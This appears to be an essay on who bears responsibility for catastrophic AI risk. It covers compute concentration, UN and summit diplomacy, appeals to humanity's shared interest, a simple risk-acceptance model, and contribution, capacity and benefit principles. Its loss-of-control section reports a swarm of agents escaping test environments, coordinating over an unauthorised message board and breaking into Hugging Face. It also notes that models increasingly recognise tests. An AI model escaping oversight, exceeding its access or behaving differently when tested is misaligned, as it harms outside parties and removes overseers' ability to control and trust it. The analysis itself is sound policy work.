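# Responsibility for catastrophic AI risk: how it divides among developers, states and affected groups

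## Who builds advanced AI, who governs it and what could go wrong

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting breakdown of societies. It includes existential risk, the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Governments began to address the subject through diplomacy in 2023, amid a dispute over who has a duty to prevent such harm. Some say that everyone must help because everyone has an interest in avoiding catastrophe. Others answer that a few companies and two states create most of the danger, and that most of the people who would suffer from it have no say. Judging between these views requires knowing who builds the technology and being clear about what "responsible" means.

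Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model on vast amounts of text, code and images, using thousands of specialised chips, sometimes for more than 100 days, until the model predicts the next piece of data well. Developers now also offer models as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

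### What could go wrong

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a working system to do harm. For example, a model might walk a small group with no training in biology through making and releasing a contagious virus. Some states have long had such skills, and the fear is that many more people will acquire them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists biotechnology among the fields in which novices may gain dangerous abilities, along with fraud and cyberattacks. The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete so far. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Defenders can use the same discovery to repair the flaw, so the harm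 depends largely on whether they or attackers get such a model first.

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. A system does something nobody authorised, and the people in charge cannot stop it, or notice too late. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated over an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was not a catastrophe, and a similar incident would become one only if the systems were more capable, had access to more important things and had outpaced their safeguards. The United Nations panel gives some support to the idea that safeguards are not keeping up. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems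 are lacking, and that leading models are getting better at recognising a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

The remaining danger is conflict or concentrated power, which AI could cause even while working exactly as its owners intend. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists war between major powers and weaker nuclear deterrence among its concerns. If a nuclear-armed government believes its rival will soon have AI that can locate its missile submarines, it has a reason to strike, or threaten to, while it still can. Inside a country, a ruler who can automate surveillance and policing no longer depends on thousands of officials who might refuse an order.

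The likelihood of any of this is disputed. In a statement published with the report, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). One can accept this and still think the probability of such harm is small.

### From the chip factory to the public

Developers of frontier models depend on a few hardware suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those chips. According to the United Nations panel, one supplier holds 80% or more of the world market at each of these steps. Nvidia's share is lower when measured by computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, attributes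 over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's own chips.

The next group is the companies that own the data centres, mainly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all of them American. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud suppliers. So a company such as Oracle, which is not known for its own frontier models, could cut off a frontier developer's access to computing power.

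A frontier developer's home state is the state whose law governs it, which for nearly all of them is the United States or China. A home state can inspect, license or stop a developer, but may choose not to. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

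Other states have less power, and how much they have varies. The Netherlands and Taiwan host suppliers that frontier developers cannot easily replace, which gives their governments some leverage. Most countries have nothing comparable, and most, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier model.

Over a billion users talk to an AI system every week, and each has very little influence unless they can get a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers publish these weights. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can do almost nothing about it. This puts a great many people in a position to misuse systems made by a handful of companies.

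The general public also includes people who don't use AI. About a quarter of the world's people are offline, and an engineered virus could infect them too. The term "affected groups" covers people who would be harmed by AI, or disadvantaged by restrictions on it, but who don't control its development.

### How few companies and countries

The United States ranks first and China second in every count of models and computing power, but the size of the gap depends on what is counted.

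Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. The United Nations panel counts 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 13 for the rest of the world. The difference is probably due to timing, since Stanford used a February 2026 snapshot of a database whose maintainers keep adding models from past years. By either count, the United States and China account for more than four in five models. Companies produced over 90% of notable models, and OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) top Stanford's list.

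These counts probably make the frontier look broader than it is. The database's curators choose "notable" models by hand, for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or citations, so a small model that meets one of these criteria counts as much as the most powerful one. The panel judges that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

Computing power, or compute, is harder to inflate. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The United Nations panel uses the better-known figures of 75% and 15%, which cover only the 500 largest known computing clusters and match a count that Epoch AI dates to May 2025.

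Ownership of AI chips is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's stock at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and Google's alone at about 25%. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American owners together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total compute. China's share is therefore somewhere between 5% and 15%, which still leaves it behind the United States.

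The table estimates how much computing power frontier developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
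|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

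The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the top two means little. The medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's holding of around 5 million is a quarter of the world's stock, the total is near 20 million, and these five developers used something like 30% of it. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* makes the same point. Only part of that 30% goes into building new models. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. A restriction on frontier research and training would therefore affect a minority of the world's AI chips.

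Most countries do not appear in such tables. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites an analysis by Oxford researchers in which only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI development needs. More than 150 countries have none.

### Where states discuss it

No single international body governs AI. A series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 nations agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Seoul, Paris and Delhi hosted later summits. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence and deliberately make no policy recommendations. The panel's first full report is due in 2027. The Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum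 for all 193 member states that first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September 2026.

Of these, only the Security Council can bind states, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. None of the others can order a developer to do anything. For now, a frontier developer's home state holds almost all the power to compel it.

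### What "responsible" can mean

People say that OpenAI, the United States or humanity is responsible for AI risk, but they often mean different things by "responsible". Suppose a company runs a chemical plant beside a town and keeps a tank of chlorine near the fence, and the wind usually blows toward the houses.

The company is responsible in the sense that it caused the danger, even if nothing ever leaks. But "responsible" can also mean having a duty to act. The company has to maintain the tank, a state inspector has to check the valves, and the fire brigade has to respond to a leak it did not cause. After a leak, "responsible" can also mean legally liable, and a court makes the liable party pay or punishes them.

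The same party may be responsible in all these ways, but it need not be. An insurer pays for damage it did not cause. A firm that buys the plant a week after the leak may take on the plant's debts. If a trespasser with no money opened the valve, he cannot compensate the town, which will still need doctors. Remedial responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, and it can fall on someone who did not cause the harm, such as a fire brigade. Arguments about AI go wrong when a speaker shifts between these meanings of responsibility, for example from "you are able to help" to "this is your fault".

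Contribution is the part an actor plays in causing or raising a risk. The company's contribution is large, while the maker of a cheap valve and the council that allowed houses by the fence made smaller ones. Capacity is an actor's ability to reduce the risk or pay for its reduction. The company could drain the tank tomorrow. A city thirty kilometres away has added nothing to the danger, but it has the region's only large hospital and could do a lot to limit the consequences.

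Exposure is how much someone stands to be harmed, including how severely the harm would affect them and how well they could recover. Two neighbours at the same distance from the tank differ in exposure if one has a car and savings and the other has asthma and no car. The company's director, who lives upwind, has very little exposure.

Frontier AI developers and their home states contribute much of the risk and have much of the capacity to reduce it. Chip and cloud suppliers have more of that capacity than their own models would suggest. In the plant example, the townspeople and the company share one government, which can inspect the tank, and one court can hear the claim if it leaks. AI differs because roughly four in five people live outside both the United States and China, and their governments have no such authority over most frontier developers.

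## What an appeal to humanity's shared interest claims

People who call for control of advanced AI usually speak on behalf of everyone. Company heads, diplomats and scientists warn of a danger to "humanity" and explain what "we" must do about it. Shared-interest framing means presenting a risk as a matter for all humanity, which is treated as having one common interest.

An appeal to humanity's shared interest can contain up to three claims. The exposure claim is that an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The interest claim is that everyone has a stake in preventing it. The duty claim is that everyone must help. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third, though the claims are easy to confuse. For example, a farmer who lives below a badly built dam can agree that a collapse would drown the whole valley and still deny that repairing the dam is his job.

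### The main texts

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The exposure claim needs no argument, since extinction kills everyone by definition. The duty claim rests on the word "priority", and the signatories did not specify whose priority it should be.

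On the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, put a dilemma to the industry leaders who had signed. If current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger is a long way off, other harms from AI are more urgent. The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the danger is some years away and preparing for it also takes years, but it is still a fair challenge to people who are building the thing they warn about.

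Governments were more specific about duties. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the countries present and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed that countries, companies, civil society and academics all have a role in making AI safe. But they gave the developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. The United States and China both signed, so both have accepted a text that describes a common danger but assigns unequal duties. The declaration is not binding and sets no penalty for developers who neglect their responsibility.

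By 2026, employees of frontier AI companies were making such appeals themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by 1,171 of them at one count in July, warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks only the US government to act, by supporting an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

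In September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

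The "we" in Amodei's title refers to different people at different steps of his proposal. He first wants frontier companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation, but he doesn't assign any of the steps to the public.

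Amodei's plan also treats China as a rival. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting the sale of advanced chips to China.

Xi Jinping has spoken for more than a decade of a "community with a shared future for mankind", and in October 2023 his government applied the idea to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative presents AI governance as a common task for all countries. It also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. Amodei and the Chinese government therefore both appeal to humanity's shared interest but disagree about export controls, which Amodei supports and the Chinese government opposes.

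### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France brought the subject to the UN Security Council during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Amodei told the Council badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and that Altman told it "We could lose control of the future to AI". Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the international community to cooperate more closely and steer AI "for humanity".

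Amodei's requests were modest compared with his warning. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he asked for better evaluation systems, common standards for testing models, and narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

US President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and recommended that countries build their own expertise and share best practices, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

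Trump and Kratsios rejected different parts of the appeal. Trump has called AI risk a "hoax", which denies the exposure claim. Kratsios's argument was about who should act, so someone who takes the danger seriously could agree with him. They could also use his point to argue for an international body that tests models, since that would be one way for governments to understand them.

The United States was also willing to talk to China, its main rival. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi visited the White House the next day and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi thus assigned the task to two states, although China's ambassador had assigned it to the international community at the Council.

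### From a shared danger to a shared duty

Written out in steps, the appeal to humanity's interest looks like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone.
2. Anyone whom an event would harm has an interest in preventing it.
3. So everyone has an interest in preventing an AI catastrophe.
4. So everyone has a duty to help prevent it.

The first line is true of extinction. It is less clearly true of smaller catastrophes, which would harm some people much more than others and might not affect some at all. It is false if the catastrophe is a ruler or a company using AI to seize lasting power, because whoever seizes it benefits. Amodei and Altman both asked the Council to prevent such a concentration of power, which is a good cause, but the people who expect to hold that power don't share an interest in preventing it.

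The second line is close to a definition. In this sense, people have an interest in whatever would leave them better off, whether or not they know or care about it. If the danger is real, a president who thinks it is a hoax has as much interest in avoiding it as anyone else.

The fourth line follows from the third only with a further premise, that anyone with an interest in preventing a harm has a duty to help prevent it, and this premise is false. In the case of the chlorine tank beside the town, the neighbour with asthma has the most to gain from a sound valve, and the director who lives upwind has the least. If interest created duty, the neighbour would have a greater duty than the director to work on the valve. Her interest instead gives her a reason to demand that the company fix it.

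A duty that falls on a group can require different things of its members. "The people on the beach must save the drowning man" can be true even if most of them can't swim. It means that a strong swimmer should go in, somebody should call an ambulance and the rest should keep out of the way. "Humanity must prevent an AI catastrophe" can be true in the same sense, without specifying what a shopkeeper in Kinshasa has to do. Climate diplomats have a similar dispute over whether "humanity" caused global warming. People on a beach can shout to one another and settle who goes in, but eight billion people have no such way to divide the work.

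Several speakers at the Council argued for a duty, but on grounds that would place it on different parties. Amodei said that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. This is probably right, but it doesn't imply that everyone must take part. An agreement between the United States, China and perhaps a dozen developers would cover nearly all frontier AI development today. The number of parties needed will grow if powerful models become cheap to train or if developers publish their weights.

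In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, says that governments cannot "outsource to private companies" their first duty, which is to protect their people. This duty requires something of every government, even one with no frontier developer, such as hardening hospitals and banks against cyberattack. But because a government owes it to its own citizens, it wouldn't give the American government any obligation to the Congolese.

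Bengio put the duty on the companies. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the companies said they were trapped in a race, he replied that the race "is not a law of nature" and that they had chosen it. He said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. If so, the builders have a duty that doesn't depend on any interest they share with the rest of us.

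A weaker version of the duty claim survives these objections. Perhaps everyone with any influence has some duty, but its content varies. A state without a frontier developer can refuse to be a route for smuggled chips, report incidents and decline to host a company fleeing regulation at home. These duties are real, but much lighter than those of a company that could stop a training run immediately. AI safety is also a global public good, meaning that nobody can keep anyone else from benefiting from it. This explains why states are tempted to leave the work to others, but not how much each of them owes.

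### Agreeing about the danger and disagreeing about the gamble

Another weakness of the interest claim is that two parties can both want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about how much risk of it to accept.

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to build a new system. With probability *p* the project ends in a catastrophe that costs each party 1,000, whatever the units. Otherwise it succeeds, which brings the developer 100 and an outsider 10. If the developer doesn't build the system, nobody gains or loses anything. Call the benefit of success *B* and the loss *L*. On average, the gamble pays when

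(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The developer's limit is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The outsider's is 10/1,010, or about 1.0%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's average result | Outsider's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +94.5 | +5.0 |
| 2% | +78.0 | −10.2 |
| 5% | +45.0 | −40.5 |
| 10% | −10.0 | −91.0 |

When the probability of catastrophe is between 1.0% and 9.1%, the developer wants to go ahead and the outsider wants it to stop. They agree on that probability and would lose the same amount, so they disagree only because the developer would benefit more.

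The developer and the outsider disagree about acceptable risk however large the loss is, as long as it is finite. If the loss rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, their limits fall to about 0.01% for the developer and 0.001% for the outsider. Both become far more careful, but the developer still accepts ten times as much risk. They agree only if the loss counts as infinite, in which case neither should accept any risk.

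The developer could offer the outsider a share of the gains in return for agreement. At a risk of 5%, the outsider would need about 43 more if the project succeeds, and the developer could give up about 47 without ending up worse off, so they can strike a bargain. With a second outsider on the same terms, the developer would have to give up about 85, which is more than it can offer, and frontier AI has billions of outsiders.

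Competition leads the developer to accept even more risk. Suppose a rival will go ahead anyway, at a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the developer stays out, it gets only an outsider's 10 if the rival succeeds, and it loses the same 1,000 in a catastrophe. If it joins in, it gets the full 100 from success, so it gains by joining as long as this raises the total risk to no more than about 12.8%. A developer that would accept at most a 9.1% risk when alone would therefore help create a 12% risk.

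Some employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe their industry in much these terms. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off with a slower arrival. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Gao and Bengio can both be right, because the race changes what a company loses by stopping but leaves it free to stop. At the Council, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe.

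The numbers are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that outsiders gain less. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who has such a disease today and owns no shares in any AI company might accept more risk than a healthy engineer at OpenAI. Outsiders also differ among themselves in how much risk they would accept, which is another reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know how much risk humanity wants to run.

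### Speaking for humanity

People distrusted such announcements long before AI. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, wrote in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He thought politics always divides friends from enemies, and that humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least on this planet. A state that claims to fight for humanity therefore denies its opponent a word that belongs to both sides, and treats that opponent as an enemy of mankind against whom anything is allowed.

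Some Chinese commentary on Amodei's essay follows the same logic. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

Extinction is a good but limited answer to Schmitt. It would spare nobody, so humanity does face a common danger, and that danger isn't another group of people. But a speaker can be right about the danger and still prefer the remedy that suits his own side. Embedded evaluators burden Anthropic, which volunteered for them, while export controls mainly burden China, which did not volunteer. There may be a good case for the controls, such as Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But that case can't rest on humanity's shared interest, because about a sixth of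 humanity is Chinese.

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raise a different worry in *Existential Security* (2023). When governments treat human survival as a security problem, they treat it as an emergency, and in an emergency people accept secrecy, surveillance and force that they would otherwise resist. No world government exists to use such powers on humanity's behalf, so the strongest states would use them. Lazar and colleagues had a similar fear about companies, warning that the rules AI leaders were proposing would cement those leaders' own power. They distrusted anyone who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

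This warning is serious, but the measures under discussion in 2026 are mostly tests, evaluators and incident reports, which are a long way from emergency rule. Weak states also appeal to humanity. In Shanghai that July, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that technology which will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). At the Security Council, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to developing countries being "mere users" of technologies that others design. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* adds that 128 delegations raised AI in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five four years before. In November, Pakistan's ambassador told the Council that technology should address challenges "facing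 the entire humanity" and asked for developing countries to take part in shaping it, as Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports. A country with no frontier developer and few chips has few arguments for a say in decisions about AI, and belonging to humanity is one of them.

Shared language also builds coalitions, as *Pacing the Frontier* shows. Its signatories work for companies that compete fiercely, and they disagree about pacing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed although he does not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the drafters for leaving out the full scale of the threat,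 which let people sign without endorsing any particular view of it. But a coalition built this way may break up once a member has to give something up.

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that such broad agreement creates an "illusion of neutrality". Because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, a focus on it looks impartial, but they think it draws attention away from present harms and from arguments about power. They blame longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and no rights violation today can outweigh the result. They also suspect a bias toward dangers that are easy to model. Rights abuses could erode democracy, and weakened democracies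 could then fail to cooperate against a later threat. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI and gets much less attention.

The criticism of the arithmetic is strong, but an appeal to humanity's interest does not need the arithmetic, because the deaths of the people now alive would be reason enough for concern. Müller and Spielkamp also say that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies, because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns. That is plausible when a company pays for some safety research and otherwise carries on as before, but much less plausible when the worry leads to a limit on the speed of development, which would immediately cost a frontier developer money.

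Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, argues that a common cause can leave nobody answerable. In *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an article for IPS Journal in October 2026, she points out that Bengio was the only invited speaker at the Security Council from outside the industry. Apart from the representatives of member states, the Council heard no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South. It did not discuss AI's effects on jobs and inequality, and many members were anxious not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

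An appeal to a common cause can still be specific. The Bletchley Declaration gave developers a special responsibility within a shared task, but it did not provide anyone to enforce that responsibility. Ramos's candidate is the international agency that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed to oversee frontier AI. Their proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations. Ramos would add compulsory registers of risks and an emergency mechanism.

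She argues that governments can set up such a body quickly when they want to, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and with the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. But both examples fit poorly with her complaint about who was included. A group of industrialised countries founded the energy agency and the G7 founded the task force, and they moved fast partly because they did not wait for other countries.

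## Contribution, capacity and benefit as grounds for duty

If humanity has a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, someone still has to decide who does what. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), the political philosopher David Miller warned that when a duty falls on "human beings collectively", nobody has a defined obligation and each can pass the job to someone else.

Philosophers writing about climate change have mostly used three reasons for giving one party more of the work than another: it helped to cause the problem, it can do something about it, or it gains from the activity behind it. In the chlorine tank case, these reasons apply respectively to the chemical company, the city with the large hospital and the shareholders who live abroad. Miller warns that people often accept a principle because it places the burden on whoever they already thought should bear it, which in climate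 debates usually means the United States. The same bias could lead people who already dislike OpenAI to accept a principle because it places the burden on OpenAI.

### Contribution

Under the contribution principle, whoever helps to create a danger should bear the cost of reducing it, and those who contribute more should bear more. Its best-known form is "the polluter pays". The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, compares it to the rule that children should clean up their own mess. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to avoid damage that would cost more than the company gains from it. The rule is also fair, because without it the company keeps the benefit and pushes the cost onto people who never agreed to it.

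Frontier developers contribute most directly to the risk, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Investors pay for the training. Nvidia and TSMC supply the chips, though they also supply similar ones for weather forecasting and drug research. A home state contributes when it subsidises or protects its developers, and perhaps when it merely permits them. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe contributes only a little revenue and possibly some training data.

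Contributors often plead ignorance, but Shue argues that this excuses them only from punishment, not from responsibility. The owners of the first coal-burning factories did not know that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and most pioneers of machine learning did not expect to endanger anyone. In Shue's view, someone who breaks a thing by accident does not deserve punishment, but if he says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up", he treats the other person as a servant. Miller agrees that a polluter who could not have known better still has to repair the damage, unless the causal link is very indirect or the process also brought large benefits to the wider community. AI companies will want to use the second exception, but many of the benefits they cite are still forecasts.

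Ignorance is a poor defence for today's frontier developers. Miller suggests that the risk of global warming was common knowledge by about 1985. Altman and Amodei signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, and their companies have built more powerful systems since.

Contributions are harder to measure when the danger does not grow steadily. Miller imagines ten people crossing a desert with one camel, which collapses when the ninth person adds her bags. The first person cannot excuse himself by saying his own bags caused no trouble, because he could see that more were coming. Miller thinks early emitters of greenhouse gases were in a different position, because they knew little about warming and could not know what their successors would do. Their emissions alone would also have done much less harm than the total did.

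AI probably has thresholds too. A thousand models that cannot help design a virus may be less dangerous than one that can, so the makers of older models could claim to resemble the early emitters. Joseph Chan, who commented on Miller's lecture, offered a comparison that is less favourable to early contributors. One group has traded for years across a fallen tree trunk used as a bridge. When a second group starts trading too, everyone notices that the trunk is worn out. Chan thinks the first group should pay most of the cost of a new bridge. Miller replies that this assumes that each crossing wore the trunk a little and that the groups own it jointly. Early AI models may have contributed to later risk in a similar way. ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field, even though it was not a threat to civilisation in 2022.

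### Capacity

Under the capacity principle, those best able to reduce a danger, or to pay for reducing it, should do more. Shue defends a financial version, usually called the ability-to-pay principle. He argues that among parties "all of whom are bound to contribute to some common endeavour", the richest should normally contribute most. In this version, wealth affects the size of a party's share but does not create the duty to contribute.

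Shue illustrates the principle with three parties with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, where the poorest needs $750 a year to survive. If each gives a third, the richest pays $3,000 and lives comfortably on the rest. The poorest pays only $300 but is left with $600, which is too little to live on. Shue therefore prefers rates that rise with wealth. He accepts that high rates may discourage people from producing more, but points out that although people need some incentive to work, it doesn't have to be the largest possible.

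With AI, the ability to pay and the ability to act often belong to different parties. Norway could fund a lot of safety research but cannot stop a training run in California. ASML could withhold its machines from chipmakers. Both frontier developers and the American government can pay and act. A large investor can refuse the next round of funding, while someone whose pension fund holds a few Nvidia shares can do very little. An individual user can also do very little, but a government that buys AI for a million civil servants has some bargaining power.

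One objection to assigning duties by capacity is that it rewards neglect, since a government that built a good AI testing institute would have more duties than one that dismissed its experts. A possible reply is to count the capacity an actor could build at reasonable cost as well as the capacity it already has. It also helps to separate the duty to act from the duty to pay. After a chlorine leak, for example, the city hospital should treat the injured immediately and bill the chemical company later. The political theorist Simon Caney takes a compatible view of climate change, using a modified ability-to-pay principle to supplement the polluter-pays principle.

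### Benefit

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gain from an activity that endangers others should bear some of the burden, even if they did not create the danger. Investors in frontier developers are the clearest case. A shareholder may earn many times her stake if AI succeeds, but cannot lose more than the stake if it goes wrong, however many people it harms. Chip suppliers earn money whichever developer wins. The states where developers are based gain tax revenue, jobs and military power.

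Users gain too, but many of them pay for what they get. Shue makes a similar point about industrialisation. He says that poor countries mostly had to buy the benefits rich countries point to, such as new medicines, and often went into debt to do so. A clinic in Nairobi that pays the full price for an AI service likewise owes the developer nothing more.

People also receive some benefits without seeking them. A patient who recovers because of a drug designed with AI never asked anyone to race toward superhuman systems, and it would be odd to hold her responsible for the risk. Miller's example of a stolen painting helps to distinguish her from an investor in an AI company. A man who learns that his grandfather stole the painting in his hall is not to blame for the theft, but he is responsible for perpetuating an injustice if he keeps it. Similarly, an investor who knows that the company's own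 leaders warn of extinction, and who keeps the shares for the return, is knowingly keeping a benefit that comes from creating that risk.

The comparison depends on the theft. Miller points out that the argument fails without an original wrong, for example if the grandfather took the picture in place of an unpaid debt. Benefit alone therefore gives little support for a duty. To apply the argument to investors, one must first show that the developers are wronging other people, or at least placing unfair burdens on them. Shue accuses states of this in an essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), where he writes that they try to keep all the benefits of economic activity for the nation while evading accountability for pollution that affects the whole planet.

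### Miller's connections

Miller includes all of these grounds in his theory of remedial responsibility, set out in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He starts from a bad situation and looks for anyone with a special connection to it. Dzah, in a thesis on the theory, lists six such connections: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, benefit and community. Moral responsibility involves blame. Outcome responsibility means answering for the results of one's actions even without blame, as with a polluter who did not know about the harm. Community covers ties such as a shared nationality. On Dzah's reading, all six count equally.

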